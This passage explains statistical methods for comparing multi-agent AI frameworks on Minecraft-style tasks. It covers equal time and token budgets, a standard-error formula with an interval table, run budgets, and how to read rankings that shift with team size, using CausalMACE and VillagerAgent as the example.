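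To compare frameworks on equal time, researchers should stop every run at the same wall-clock limit and record completion at several points, such as after two, five and ten minutes. If the game runs in real time, a slow model service can change the ranking, so they should also repeat the test in paused mode. To compare frameworks on equal tokens, they should count prompts, messages and failed attempts towards the limit.

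#### Repeat the runs and publish intervals

Both frameworks should attempt the same tasks from the same starting maps, so that researchers can subtract one score from the other for each task. If there are $n$ tasks and $r$ runs per task, the standard error of the average difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{task}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{run}^2}{r}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_{task}$ measures how much the true difference between the frameworks varies from task to task, and $\sigma_{run}$ measures how much the difference varies when both frameworks repeat the same task. If $\sigma_{task}$ and $\sigma_{run}$ are both 20 points, the intervals are as follows.

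| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs per framework | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±5.5 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±3.2 points |

Adding new tasks improves the estimate more than repeating runs does, as long as the tasks are really different. Some repetition is still necessary to show whether a framework succeeds on a task reliably or only occasionally. Three runs per task is a reasonable start.

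The full test is large but feasible. Testing three frameworks at six team sizes on 100 tasks, with three runs of each combination, takes 5,400 runs. At ten minutes each, that is 900 hours of play, which 30 servers could finish in 30 hours. If the budget is smaller, dropping the same team sizes for every framework is better than testing different frameworks at different sizes.

### When the ranking changes with team size

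Suppose framework A leads by 10 points with two agents and framework B leads by 8 points with six. Then A is better for pairs and B is better for teams of six, on these tasks and with this model, but neither is better in general. Averaging over team sizes would hide this difference, and the winner would depend on which sizes the researchers included.

Readers should check whether a change in a framework's lead could be due to chance before they extrapolate it to larger teams. CausalMACE's lead over VillagerAgent in construction is 20.14 points with two agents and 13.28 with three. If scores have a standard deviation of 35, the 95% interval for this change of 6.86 points is about 14 points either way. Readers therefore cannot tell from these data whether the lead shrinks as teams grow, or predict whether VillagerAgent would catch up with six agents.

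The tasks may also change with team size, as VillagerBench's escape rooms do. A framework that first takes the lead with six agents may then be better at the harder puzzles rather than at managing more agents.

Someone who has to use a certain number of agents can choose the framework that performs best with that number. Someone free to choose the team size can compare each framework at its own best size, within the same time or token limit. They should find that size on one set of tasks and measure the final score on another. Otherwise, a framework with results for six team sizes has more chances of a lucky high score than one with results for two.
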